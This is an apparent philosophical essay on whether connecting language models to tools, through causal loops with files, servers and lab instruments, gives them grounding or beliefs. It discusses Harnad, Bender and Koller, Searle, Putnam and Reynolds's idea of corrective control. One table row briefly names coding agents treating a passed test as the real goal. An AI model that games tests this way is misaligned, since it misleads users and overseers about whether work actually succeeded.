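# Tool use, contact with the world, and belief in language models

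## What text-only models lack and what tools add

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It gets its abilities from training on a very large body of writing, not from rules written out by a programmer. People often say that a chatbot "thinks" a shop closes at six or "believes" that a piece of code is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. One argument that they are not is that a program which handles only text has no contact with shops or anything else the text describes.

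Developers have since connected models to tools, which are programs that search the web, run code, or read and change files, and return the results to the model. On one view, this gives models the contact with the world they lacked, and on another it gives them only more text. Deciding between these views requires knowing how the models work and what that contact was supposed to be.

### Training on text

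Training operates on tokens: whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks, which together make up a fixed list. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the task as estimating

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers), revises each vector in light of the surrounding tokens, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token on the list.

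An automatic procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the document, and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. After training on trillions of words, developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In a second stage, called post-training, they turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the input and computing the next one.

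The first stage of training checks the model's predictions only against text. If a tutorial in the training data contains the sentence "the server listens on port 8080", predicting 8080 at that point lowers the model's loss, whether or not any server ever listened there. Predicting a typing error in the text would lower the loss just as much.

A finished model may do more than predict tokens, since a network might come to compute many other things in order to predict well. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from the training task that the model only predicts tokens. That inference mistakes the task that shaped the system for a complete account of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. The training set-up supports the narrower conclusion that a text-only model (one whose training data and inputs are text, with no tools, sensors or live sources) gets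 whatever it has through text and people's judgments of text.

### The charge that nothing connects the words to things

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the worry its name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one unfamiliar string of characters only leads to more unfamiliar strings, never to what any of them means. This is very hard for a person who already speaks a language, though code-breakers have managed comparable feats by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language. Grounding would break the circle by connecting a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. Without it, in Harnad's view, the symbols in a computer are like the words in a book, which have meaning only because readers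 supply it.

Harnad's argument was aimed at AI that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution, since they might learn to link names to sensory input, so the argument does not automatically apply to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates it for them. The symbols in older programs were arbitrary, since any other marks would have worked as well. A model's vectors are less arbitrary, because training places tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, so "server" should end up nearer to "router" than to "raisin". But these are still only relations between words, like those in the Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière nonetheless think the problem can be solved, and that some text-only models may already have solved it with the help of human feedback. They add that a system could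 have grounded states and still understand nothing.

Harnad argued that defenders of symbolic AI badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. They used to claim that a symbol system need only be connected to peripheral devices in order to "see" those objects. Attaching a camera does not determine which of the things in view a given symbol stands for, and the same presumably goes for attaching a file system.

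In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the charge directly against language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is superb at detecting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

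In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus impersonating B manages small talk with A. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it passes as B by sending the kind of compliment B used to send. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks desperately how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't help, because a useful answer requires mapping words onto sticks and bears.

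Bender and Koller's octopus argument defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Understanding means recovering i from e. The octopus observes only expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions determines which intents go with them. The intents must concern something outside language, but that something need not be a physical object. Their own examples include bank accounts and computer file systems. An agent that works only with software therefore does not fail their test merely because it has no contact with physical objects.

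Bender and Koller also make the argument about program code. They imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program returns for a given input, and is then asked to execute a program. They hold that the request is hopeless, since they take the meaning of a program to be its mapping from inputs to outputs, and the model has observed neither. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller granted that a learner able to identify and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding". This concession is substantial because a tool that runs code produces such pairs on demand, which is one reason to think that tools weaken the octopus argument.

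The argument has been a poor forecast of how models behave. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got a useless reply. Current models answer such questions sensibly, and often work out what a short program returns without running it. These models are an imperfect test of the argument, since many of them learn from images and feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller had also allowed that imitation might score well on tests without amounting to understanding. Their claim about meaning could therefore still be right, but the failures that illustrated it in 2020 no longer support it.

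### From meaning to belief

These arguments concern meaning, and extending them to belief takes a further step. A belief is roughly a state that represents things as being a certain way and is true or false depending on whether they are that way. It normally changes with evidence and influences what the believer does. If a person believes that a particular server uses port 9090, the belief is about that server, and the server's actual setting makes it true or false. If nothing connects a model's internal states to any server, it is hard to see what would make one of those states a belief about this server rather than another server or none at all. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has raised a related doubt about whether bare language models have beliefs.

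Belief requires less than knowledge. Somebody can believe that the port is 8080 when it is 9090, but this would not count as knowledge because it is false. Most philosophers add that knowledge requires good grounds, which a lucky guess lacks. Belief is also separate from consciousness on the usual view. A sleeping accountant still believes that seven is prime, even though she is not thinking about it. A minority of philosophers hold that only conscious beings can have beliefs. Everyone else can ask whether a system has beliefs without deciding whether it feels anything.

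What makes a state a belief, then? Three families of theory matter for language models.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if crediting it with beliefs best explains its behaviour. For example, if the easiest way to predict what a system will do is to suppose it believes the port is 9090, then on this view that is most of what it takes for the system to believe it.

On causal accounts, a state is about the server's port because of its causal or informational links to that port, much as a thermometer's reading is about the temperature of the room the thermometer is in, not the room next door. In one version, teleosemantics, the state's content also depends on a history of selection, in which a process such as evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information.

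On action-based accounts, a state is a belief because of how it guides the believer's own actions towards the believer's own goals. Part of believing that the server is on port 9090 is being disposed to connect to that port when you want to reach the server. On this view, it would be hard to attribute beliefs to a system with no goals of its own, however accurate its sentences were.

### The harness and its cycle

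A model by itself cannot open a file. It computes probabilities over tokens, and if it produces the text of a command, something else has to run it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. The harness, which engineers also call a scaffold, is an ordinary program around the model. The model and harness, running together in repeated cycles, make up an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents by what they do, which is to act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback, so the word does not by itself imply a mind.

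One cycle goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It typically contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool with the format for requesting it, and the user's message.
2. The model produces tokens. If some of them fit the agreed format, for instance the name of a file-reading tool followed by the name of a file, the harness treats them as a tool call.
3. The harness executes the call, which means that it runs the search, the program or the file edit with the details the model supplied.
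4. The harness collects whatever comes back, such as the contents of a file or an error message. This is the tool result. The harness turns it into tokens and appends it to the text so far.
5. The harness sends the whole lengthened text to the model, which produces its next tokens. These may contain another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats, or a final answer to the user.

A model's weights normally stay the same while an agent works on a task. The information the agent gathers is in the growing text, and if the harness deletes that text without saving notes elsewhere, the model starts the next task with no trace of it. Tool results also reach the model as tokens, like the rest of its input. Those who doubt that tools make any difference to belief can base an argument on this fact.

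### The server and its port

Suppose a user asks an agent which port a web server on her machine uses, and wants the server moved to 8080 if it is on some other port. (A port is a number by which the operating system directs network traffic to the right program. Two programs cannot normally listen on the same one at the same address.)

Before making any tool call, the agent writes that the server probably uses port 8080. This guess comes from training, since many tutorials and sample files set web servers to 8080. A text-only model could not have checked it.

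The agent then calls a tool that reads the server's configuration file, and the result contains the line "port = 9090". The agent's next output gives 9090 as the current port. It changes the port in the file to 8080, as the user wanted, and calls a tool that starts the server. The server fails to start, and the tool returns an error message: port 8080 is already in use. The agent changes the port back to 9090, starts the server successfully, and tells the user that it is running on 9090 because another program on the machine is using 8080.

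The formula from training also describes the step from 8080 to 9090. The probabilities here are invented, and each number is treated as a single token for simplicity. Given only the user's question, the model might assign 8080 a probability of 0.6 and 9090 a probability of 0.01. With the contents of the file in its input, it might assign them 0.01 and 0.97. The function and the weights are the same in both cases, and only the text to the right of the bar in P(token | text so far) has changed. Engineers freely use "guess", "read" and "revise" as convenient verbs for this process, but that does not settle whether the change was a change of belief.

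Real agents do far more than this. The evaluation group METR scores them by their 50% time horizon, the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But when Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

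Competence of this kind does not settle whether the agent, in moving from 8080 to 9090, gained something that belief requires. A sceptic can point out that the model would have computed exactly the same probabilities if no server had existed and someone had typed "port = 9090" into the same place in its input. An opponent can reply that there was a server, that the agent's own edit changed how that server started, and that the state of the machine determined which message came back.

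## When a tool call forms a causal loop with the world

The sceptic and the opponent are both right about the server, because the sceptic holds the model's input fixed while the opponent lets it vary with the machine. Both descriptions also fit a person reading a thermometer. If the same light reaches her eyes, she gives the same answer whatever the temperature of the room. So the sceptic's observation doesn't show that the agent lacks contact with the server, unless people lack contact with temperatures too. A better test is to ask what the output would be if the outside thing were different and everything between the two worked as usual.

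### Two conditions on a loop

Let Wₜ be the state of some outside thing at step t, Aₜ the system's action at that step, and Oₜ the tool result. In a working agent they depend on one another as follows:

Oₜ = g(Wₜ, Aₜ)

Aₜ₊₁ = f(Oₜ, Aₜ, earlier text)

Wₜ₊₁ = h(Wₜ, Aₜ, other causes)

The result of a file-reading tool call depends on which file the call names and what that file contains. The system's next action depends on that result. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the result affects how likely each action is. The next state of whatever the system acts on, such as a file, depends on its previous state, what the system did to it, and anything else that affects it, such as another user.

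To intervene on a variable, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, is to set it to a chosen value from outside and let the rest of the mechanism run. Pearl writes this as "do". A loop closes only if two conditions hold:

- Inward: for some values w and w′, P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(Wₜ = w)) ≠ P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(Wₜ = w′)). Changing the outside thing would change what the system does next.
- Outward: for some actions a and a′, P(Wₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ = a)) ≠ P(Wₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ = a′)). Changing what the system does would change the outside thing.

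W has to be the same thing in both conditions. An agent that reads a weather report and writes a log file depends on the weather and affects the log, but it doesn't form a loop with either. Even with a single W, the conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient, because the system's effect on W also has to be detectable in the next result. For example, an agent might be able to switch a port between 8080 and 8081 but only check whether the port is above 9000. Both conditions hold, but the check gives the same result whichever of the two ports the agent chooses.

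One action can also influence the next without going through anything outside the text, because the harness keeps the agent's own tool calls in the text. An agent that has issued a command to set the port to 8080 may report 8080 whether or not the edit took effect. An experimenter could check for this by letting the edit go through, restoring the old value without telling the agent, and comparing what the agent does next with what it does in an undisturbed run.

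In the server example, the agent's first guess meets neither condition. It would have guessed 8080 whatever the real port was. Reading the configuration file meets the inward condition, since the agent would have reported 7070 if the file had contained 7070, but not the outward one, since reading doesn't change the file. The edit then meets the outward condition. The failed start closes the loop. The error message depended both on another program using port 8080 and on the agent's edit. Without the edit, the server would have started normally on 9090. The message then led the agent to change the port back. The loop covers only a few facts about one machine, and not, for example, the user's reasons for wanting 8080.

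### Ways into and out of language

Sellars (1954) discussed something close to these two conditions in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, which compares speaking a language to playing a game with positions and moves. Inferring "this is coloured" from "this is red" is a move within the game. Seeing a red thing and responding with "this is red" is a language-entry transition, which starts outside language. Going from "I shall now raise my hand" to raising it is a transition out of language, which Sellars called a departure and later writers often call an exit.

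In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined a machine that converses well enough to pass for a person but has no sense organs and can act only by producing words. Its program produces sentences in response to other sentences, but the presence of an apple can't cause it to say "I see an apple", and saying "I am going to buy some apples" can't lead it to buy any. Two such machines, connected to each other, would keep conversing even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine's talk about apples only manipulates syntax and doesn't refer to apples.

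Making the world disappear is an extreme intervention on W. A text-only model would carry on as before, like Putnam's machine, as long as its own computer survived. But an agent working on a server would get an error from its next tool call, and its output would change. So Putnam's argument, as he stated it, doesn't apply to agents with tools.

A causal loop with the world falls well short of showing that a model's words refer. Putnam argued in the same chapter that a system can have inputs and outputs without its words referring to what one would expect. His brains in a vat are in a closed loop with a computer, which is wired to their nerve endings and adjusts the signals coming in to fit the signals going out. Putnam still denied that their word "tree" refers to trees, because no tree ever had anything to do with how they use it. At most it refers to whatever in the computer produces their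 tree-like experiences. If Putnam is right, a loop can help to connect words only with what is actually in the loop, so an agent that edits files may be in a position to refer to files, but editing them doesn't help it refer to coconuts.

The demand for exits is the more doubtful half of Putnam's test. A person who becomes completely paralysed can't fetch an apple, but she can still think about apples. A defender of the demand can answer that she learned the word while she could move. Someone paralysed from birth would be a harder case, and I suspect most people would say that she, too, could think about the apples she sees. If so, reference depends mostly on the inward condition, and the outward one needs some other justification, most plausibly its role in belief.

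### Search, code, files and instruments

Web search is mostly input. If a page had said something different, the search result and the agent's answer could have been different too, so the inward condition holds for the page. It holds for the thing the page describes only if somebody updates the page when that thing changes. A search query leaves an entry in the search company's logs but has almost no effect on the page or the thing it describes. An agent can affect what it finds later if it can also do more than search, such as post comments or place orders.

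Running code is different because the result may be a string that nobody has ever written. If an agent writes a program to add up every prime number below an arbitrary nine-digit limit, a machine computes the answer when the program runs. This calculation leaves nothing lasting behind, so it doesn't close a loop through any outside state. Developing software does close a loop, because the agent changes a function, runs the tests, sees which ones failed, and changes the function again. Here W is the code and how it behaves when it runs, and both conditions plainly hold.

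Edits to files last, so an agent can change a setting on Monday and encounter the effects on Friday, even if its input contains no trace of Monday's work except what is on the disk. But files also give the simplest example of a causal loop that doesn't help check whether a belief is true. Suppose an agent writes "the server uses port 8080" in its notes and reads them an hour later. The agent and its notes affect each other, which makes a causal loop, but the server's actual port is not part of it.

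Laboratory instruments add physical measurement. The best-documented case is a project that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI made public in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 ran experiments to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals rather than in living cells.

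In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells. A plate held four copies each of 78 recipes, along with controls. Software rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out. Robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how strongly each well glowed. Another program sent the protein concentrations back to GPT-5, which designed the next round. After six rounds, 480 plates and 29,527 recipes, the cheapest recipe made protein at $422 per gram, against $698 for the best previously published result. OpenAI called the set-up a "closed-loop autonomous system".

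It is also a closed loop in the present sense. GPT-5's designs determined what was in the wells, their contents determined how much they glowed, and the concentrations went into GPT-5's input before the next designs. GPT-5 also affected the experiment through people. It criticised the scatter between copies of the same recipe, which exceeded 40%, in its early notebook entries. The staff altered several stock solutions in response, and the typical scatter on a plate fell to 17%.

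The drop in cost is weaker evidence about how much GPT-5 used the measurements. Partway through, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper reporting the previous record. Performance jumped after these changes, so it's hard to say how much of the jump came from feedback. A more direct test would be to give GPT-5 shuffled concentrations in some rounds and compare its next designs.

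The cost and speed of feedback also vary widely between tools. In mathematics and program search, a check costs almost nothing and often returns immediately. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. The protein reactions alone took about 20 hours. Measurements can also mislead. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and mixed-up samples. A newspaper report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, gives an example from Google. An agent screening molecules against the muscle protein myoglobin picked out an apparent improvement, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.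 Without the controls, it would have reached the wrong conclusion even though the loop was closed.

### Whether files and programs count as the world

Someone might accept all this for the laboratory but deny that a server setting is part of "the world", because a configuration file is a string of characters and reading it into a model's input only copies text into other text.

I don't think this works as a general objection. A running server is a physical process, and whether it holds port 9090 depends on the state of a particular machine. The agent can be wrong about that, and it can't make a sentence about the port true just by writing it. Even Bender and Koller counted file systems as outside language. The objection is right that many files are about something else. An agent that edits an inventory spreadsheet has a causal loop with the spreadsheet, but not with the boxes in the warehouse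 unless somebody counts them or moves them because of what the spreadsheet contains.

Simulations raise the same issue. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google program that keeps a detailed model of a robotic workbench in step with the real one. Each set of commands has to pass in simulation before the robots carry it out. When an agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once, the simulator rejected the plan because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then switched to seven tips. This loop was with a simulator, and it was useful because the simulator had the dimensions right.

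In another experiment, this time on a real bench, the agent diluted dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration, but the plate reader showed three of the four dyes falling by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. Dense dye was settling where the pipette tips touched the bottom of the wells. The simulator, which tracked volumes and positions, could not have revealed this fault. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed the liquid, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. An agent with a good causal loop with a simulator can therefore still need a separate one with the physical experiment.

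### Answerability and corrective control

The notes about port 8080 and the myoglobin screen both show that closing a loop doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) works out what else correction requires. He analyzes "arrangements", each made up of a model and whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors and human reviewers are active for a given task. An output is answerable to a target to the extent that discrepancies between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

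Answerability is derivative if it comes through training. People who wrote about web servers tried things out and corrected one another's mistakes, and some effects of those corrections survive in a model's weights. The guess of 8080 is therefore derivatively answerable to the facts about servers. Learning from text isn't enough for derivative answerability, though. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the effects of corrections, but the propagandists made those corrections to persuade people, so they did nothing to bring the text closer to the facts.

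Live answerability requires a current route for a new discrepancy to reach the output. Reading the configuration file provides such a route. Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated test whose records can expose errors, and weakly answerable if a text-only model produces it because such numbers are typical of that kind of report, though its meaning is the same in both cases.

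Corrective control is stronger again. An arrangement has it only if live routes let it detect and repair a fresh error, which takes five features:

1. Target access. Changes in the target reach the arrangement. Reading the current configuration file provides this, and reading last week's backup doesn't.
2. Detectability. The arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard it can consult. The agent was supposed to get the server running, and the error message showed that it wasn't.
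3. Independence of the check. The checking signal doesn't simply repeat the original error. Asking the same model again might well produce 8080 again, whereas the operating system's refusal to start the server had a different source.
4. Attribution. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. "Port 8080 is already in use" is much more helpful than "failed".
5. Effective uptake. The arrangement can make a change that improves matters, and make it in time. The agent changed the port back before it reported to the user.

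Each feature has to be present to at least some degree, and all of them have to lie along one connected path. Reynolds gives no formula for adding up the features beyond that minimum. One arrangement ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every feature and better on some. In the dye experiment, the agent detected the mismatch but blamed poor mixing, so its attribution was only partly right. A human operator found the pipette problem on video. The arrangement that included the operator had corrective control over that fault, which the agent might not have had alone.

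These five features concern what a system can do. A system that makes almost no errors has few to repair, so a low number of repairs isn't evidence that it can't make them. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents actually correct their errors.

Corrective control and a closed loop can each occur without the other. An agent that guesses 8080, reads the file and corrects its answer to 9090 has repaired an error without changing the server, so correction doesn't require the outward condition. The agent rereading its own notes has a closed loop but no independent check. Getting facts right therefore depends more on the inward route than on the ability to change things, though acting can help by producing evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist, as the failed start did.

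Reynolds calls a route decorative if it looks like a source of evidence but doesn't constrain the output in any way that bears on the target. A search may return an out-of-date page, half of a record, or a passage that matches the question's wording but not its content. The transcript then shows a source even though the relevant fact had no influence. A file-reading call is also decorative if the agent would have answered 8080 whatever the call returned. Since the transcript of a single run can't reveal this, one has to vary the route and see whether the pattern of successes and failures changes. This test applies the inward condition to a whole class of tasks.

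Reynolds derives a prediction for each type of system from the routes it has:

| Type of system | What it can draw on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Regularities in its training text | Strong where plentiful, stable text is a good guide; weak on recent, obscure, perceptual or measured facts |
| Model trained on human ratings | Raters' judgments, example answers, benchmarks | Better conversation; more accurate mainly where the raters had evidence about the facts |
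| Model with retrieval | Current records | Better on documented and updated facts; still weak where a task needs perception or experiment |
| Tool-using or coding agent | Calculators, databases, code execution, instruments | Better where it calls the right tool and interprets the result properly; best where test results guide revision; new errors from stale data or from treating a passed test as the real goal |
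| Model with images, sound or sensors | Perceptual input | Better on perceptual tasks; no general gain in measurement or practical correction |
| System with practical feedback or expert review | Outcomes and expert judgments | Better at correcting errors where feedback is prompt and competent; worse where it is sparse or indirect |

He also proposes testing a system on medical questions, some answerable from published guidelines and others requiring a current measurement of the patient. Retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the patient questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against his view.

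Reynolds acknowledges that a much simpler theory, that systems do better when they get relevant information, makes the same prediction. His more distinctive test compares two checkers that have the same information and are equally accurate on their own, one from the same model family as the system it checks and one trained separately. He expects the checker that shares fewer of the system's errors to be more useful. These are proposed experiments without results, so the framework's advantage over simpler theories has yet to be shown. I still find the five features useful for describing what is missing when a tool call fails to correct anything.

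### Correction in training and correction at run time

Developers also use tools during training. A model writes a program, an automatic checker runs it against tests, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful programs more likely. Reynolds accepts that all five features can be present during this training if the tests are good enough. Errors then change what the model later produces.

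It doesn't follow that the finished system can correct its errors. Write the model's part of the cycle as Aₜ₊₁ = f(Oₜ, Aₜ, earlier text; θ), where θ stands for the weights. During training, test results change θ. At run time θ normally stays fixed, so a change in the outside thing can affect the next action only through Oₜ. Take away the tool and that route is gone, however many test results shaped θ in the past. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker has no way, on its own, to find out whether today's sales figure is right. In Reynolds's terms, training of this kind strengthens derivative answerability without making it live. (Whether a history of such training gives the model's states their content is another matter.)

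In the server example, a model trained on thousands of similar repair jobs might acquire a firm habit of reading the configuration file before answering. That habit is a product of past loops. If the same model is used in a plain chat window with no file access, it can only guess 8080 or answer that it doesn't know this server's port.

When a user corrects a model's mistake at run time in an ordinary chat, the correction lasts only for that conversation, unless a later session loads it from a memory file and it affects the model's output there. Saving a corrected port number to a file has no effect on later sessions if the harness never opens that file again.

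Reynolds writes about what helps a system get things right, and he makes no claim about which systems have beliefs. He doesn't dispute the arguments that some language models' words refer or that their internal states have content. He also says that an arrangement need not itself be a thinking subject. For example, a thermometer that recalibrates itself against an independent standard could have corrective control over its own drift, but few people would say it has beliefs for that reason.

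A lack of corrective control doesn't rule out belief either. Reynolds discusses Izzy, a character invented by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. Izzy has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is through a text screen. He can't inspect, measure or test the things he reads about, so if everyone who writes to him makes the same mistake about a city, he may have no way to discover it. It would be odd to conclude that he has no beliefs about the city rather than false ones.

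## The objection that tools only pass on text written by others

A sceptic may think that an agent with tools is still in much the same position as Izzy. Everything it finds out about a server arrives as text, and other people wrote or designed that text. This is the relay objection:

1. Every tool result reaches the model as tokens.
2. Tokens have meaning only through the people who wrote or designed them.
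3. So tool results add nothing of a new kind to the model's training text.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) gives a clear recent version of this objection. It compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In the first, the person consults and interprets content that people have written. In the second, she prompts a model and interprets its output. The paper's diagram also has an arrow directly from people to the world, x: H → W, which stands for experiences such as seeing snow. The model's route has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues mention search, code execution and databases, but they classify whatever these tools return as more content for the model to process and a person to interpret. In their view, taking many steps doesn't help, because "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding".

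The diagram can't settle whether tools only pass on text written by others, because in it "content" means something a person authored. Classifying an error code as content therefore assumes that a person authored it, which a defender of tools would deny.

### The Chinese room and the robot

The objection is much older than language models. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Such a program would answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

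Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules a program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

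One response is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Another, the robot reply, anticipates the case for tools. Its defenders proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. They argued that the robot would understand what its symbols were about because it would perceive things, walk about and hammer nails.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules as before. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm, so the camera only gives him more symbols to work through. Searle held that any intentionality (capacity to be about something) computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program them and interpret their output.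 This is an early form of the claim that tokens get their meaning from people.

An agent closely resembles Searle's robot. The harness turns the state of a machine into symbols that the model reads, and turns the symbols that the model writes into changes to the machine.

Searle also pointed out that the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since it adds causal relations with the world. A defender of tools can accept this, having never claimed that the model's program would be enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects several replies along these lines. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had ruled out only one kind of causal link, one that runs through a little man in the robot's head, and that this doesn't show that no causal link would be enough. (Fodor later moved away from this reply.) Tim Crane suggested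 that meaning might begin to develop once the outside world could affect the room. Neither reply identifies the right causal links, so they weaken Searle's argument without showing that a camera or a file-reading tool is enough.

Harnad thinks that a system needs sensors and movement to ground its symbols, but that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding. If he is right, Searle's report that he feels no understanding inside the robot doesn't show that the robot's symbols are ungrounded.

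### The senses also deliver code

Every tool result reaches the model in coded form, but so does everything we see reach the brain. The retina converts light into electrical impulses, which travel along about a million nerve fibres and are much like the impulses in the nerve from the ear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar facts to apply Searle's argument to brains. He argued that brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, so by Searle's reasoning they shouldn't understand anything. Searle thought brains have special causal powers that programs lack. That may be right, but then the computer's problem is that it lacks those powers, not that its input is in code.

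Floridi and colleagues extend their objection to cameras and robots. They argue that an image file is a representation made with a device that people built, and that a robot processes representations where a person has experience. Their objection to web pages was that somebody else had done the work of connecting words to things. Nobody has done that work for a robot's distance sensor, so their objection is now that the robot doesn't experience anything. But Floridi and colleagues themselves distinguish perceptual grounding from causal-informational grounding, which consists of reliable channels from the world to a representation, and a working sensor looks like such a channel. They would need a separate argument to show that experience is also necessary, and most philosophers don't make consciousness a condition of belief.

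They interpret an experiment by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, in the same way. Wu and colleagues separated the tokens that described or depicted a scene from the tokens of speech about it. They measured surprisal, the −log p also used as the penalty in training. A matching scene lowered the surprisal of the corresponding word by more than how often the two occur together would predict. The researchers traced the effect to attention heads in the middle layers, components that collect information from earlier tokens and pass it to the place where the model predicts the next one. Disabling some of these heads made the predictions worse. The effect appeared in transformers, the usual design for language models, and in state-space models, but not in unidirectional LSTMs, an older design.

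Floridi and colleagues answer that the models learned a pattern connecting one set of representations with another. They are right that the experiment doesn't demonstrate contact with a live scene, since the researchers supplied the scene tokens. But the experiment does show that a model can treat part of its input as evidence about what to call something. Whether that evidence comes from the world depends on what produces the tokens, which varies by tool.

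### Formats people designed and values nobody chose

Nobody designed the code in the optic nerve, whereas people did design the formats of tool results. The claim that tokens get their meaning from people therefore carries most of the weight of the objection. Three common results show how much of it is true:

| Tool result | What people designed | What normally sets the value |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops | The convention that 0 means success and other numbers mean failure | Whether this run succeeded |
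| A file's timestamp | The calendar and the way of counting seconds | When something last changed the file, by the machine's clock |
| Temperature reading | The Celsius scale and the number of decimal places | How warm the sensor is |

With a glass thermometer, for example, people agreed on the scale and a manufacturer printed it, but the temperature determined this morning's reading of 19.

The exit code is slightly more complicated, because a programmer did write the line that returns 2 when a file is missing. But she was deciding what the program should do in that case, and didn't know whether the file would be missing from this machine today. People can also change a timestamp by hand, or feed made-up temperatures to an alarm to test it. Such a result does pass on somebody's choice, and an agent may be unable to tell it from a genuine one.

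The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what people mean by their words from natural meaning, as when spots mean measles though nobody means anything by the spots. An exit code has some of each, because it stands for failure by convention, but a particular failure causes the program to return it.

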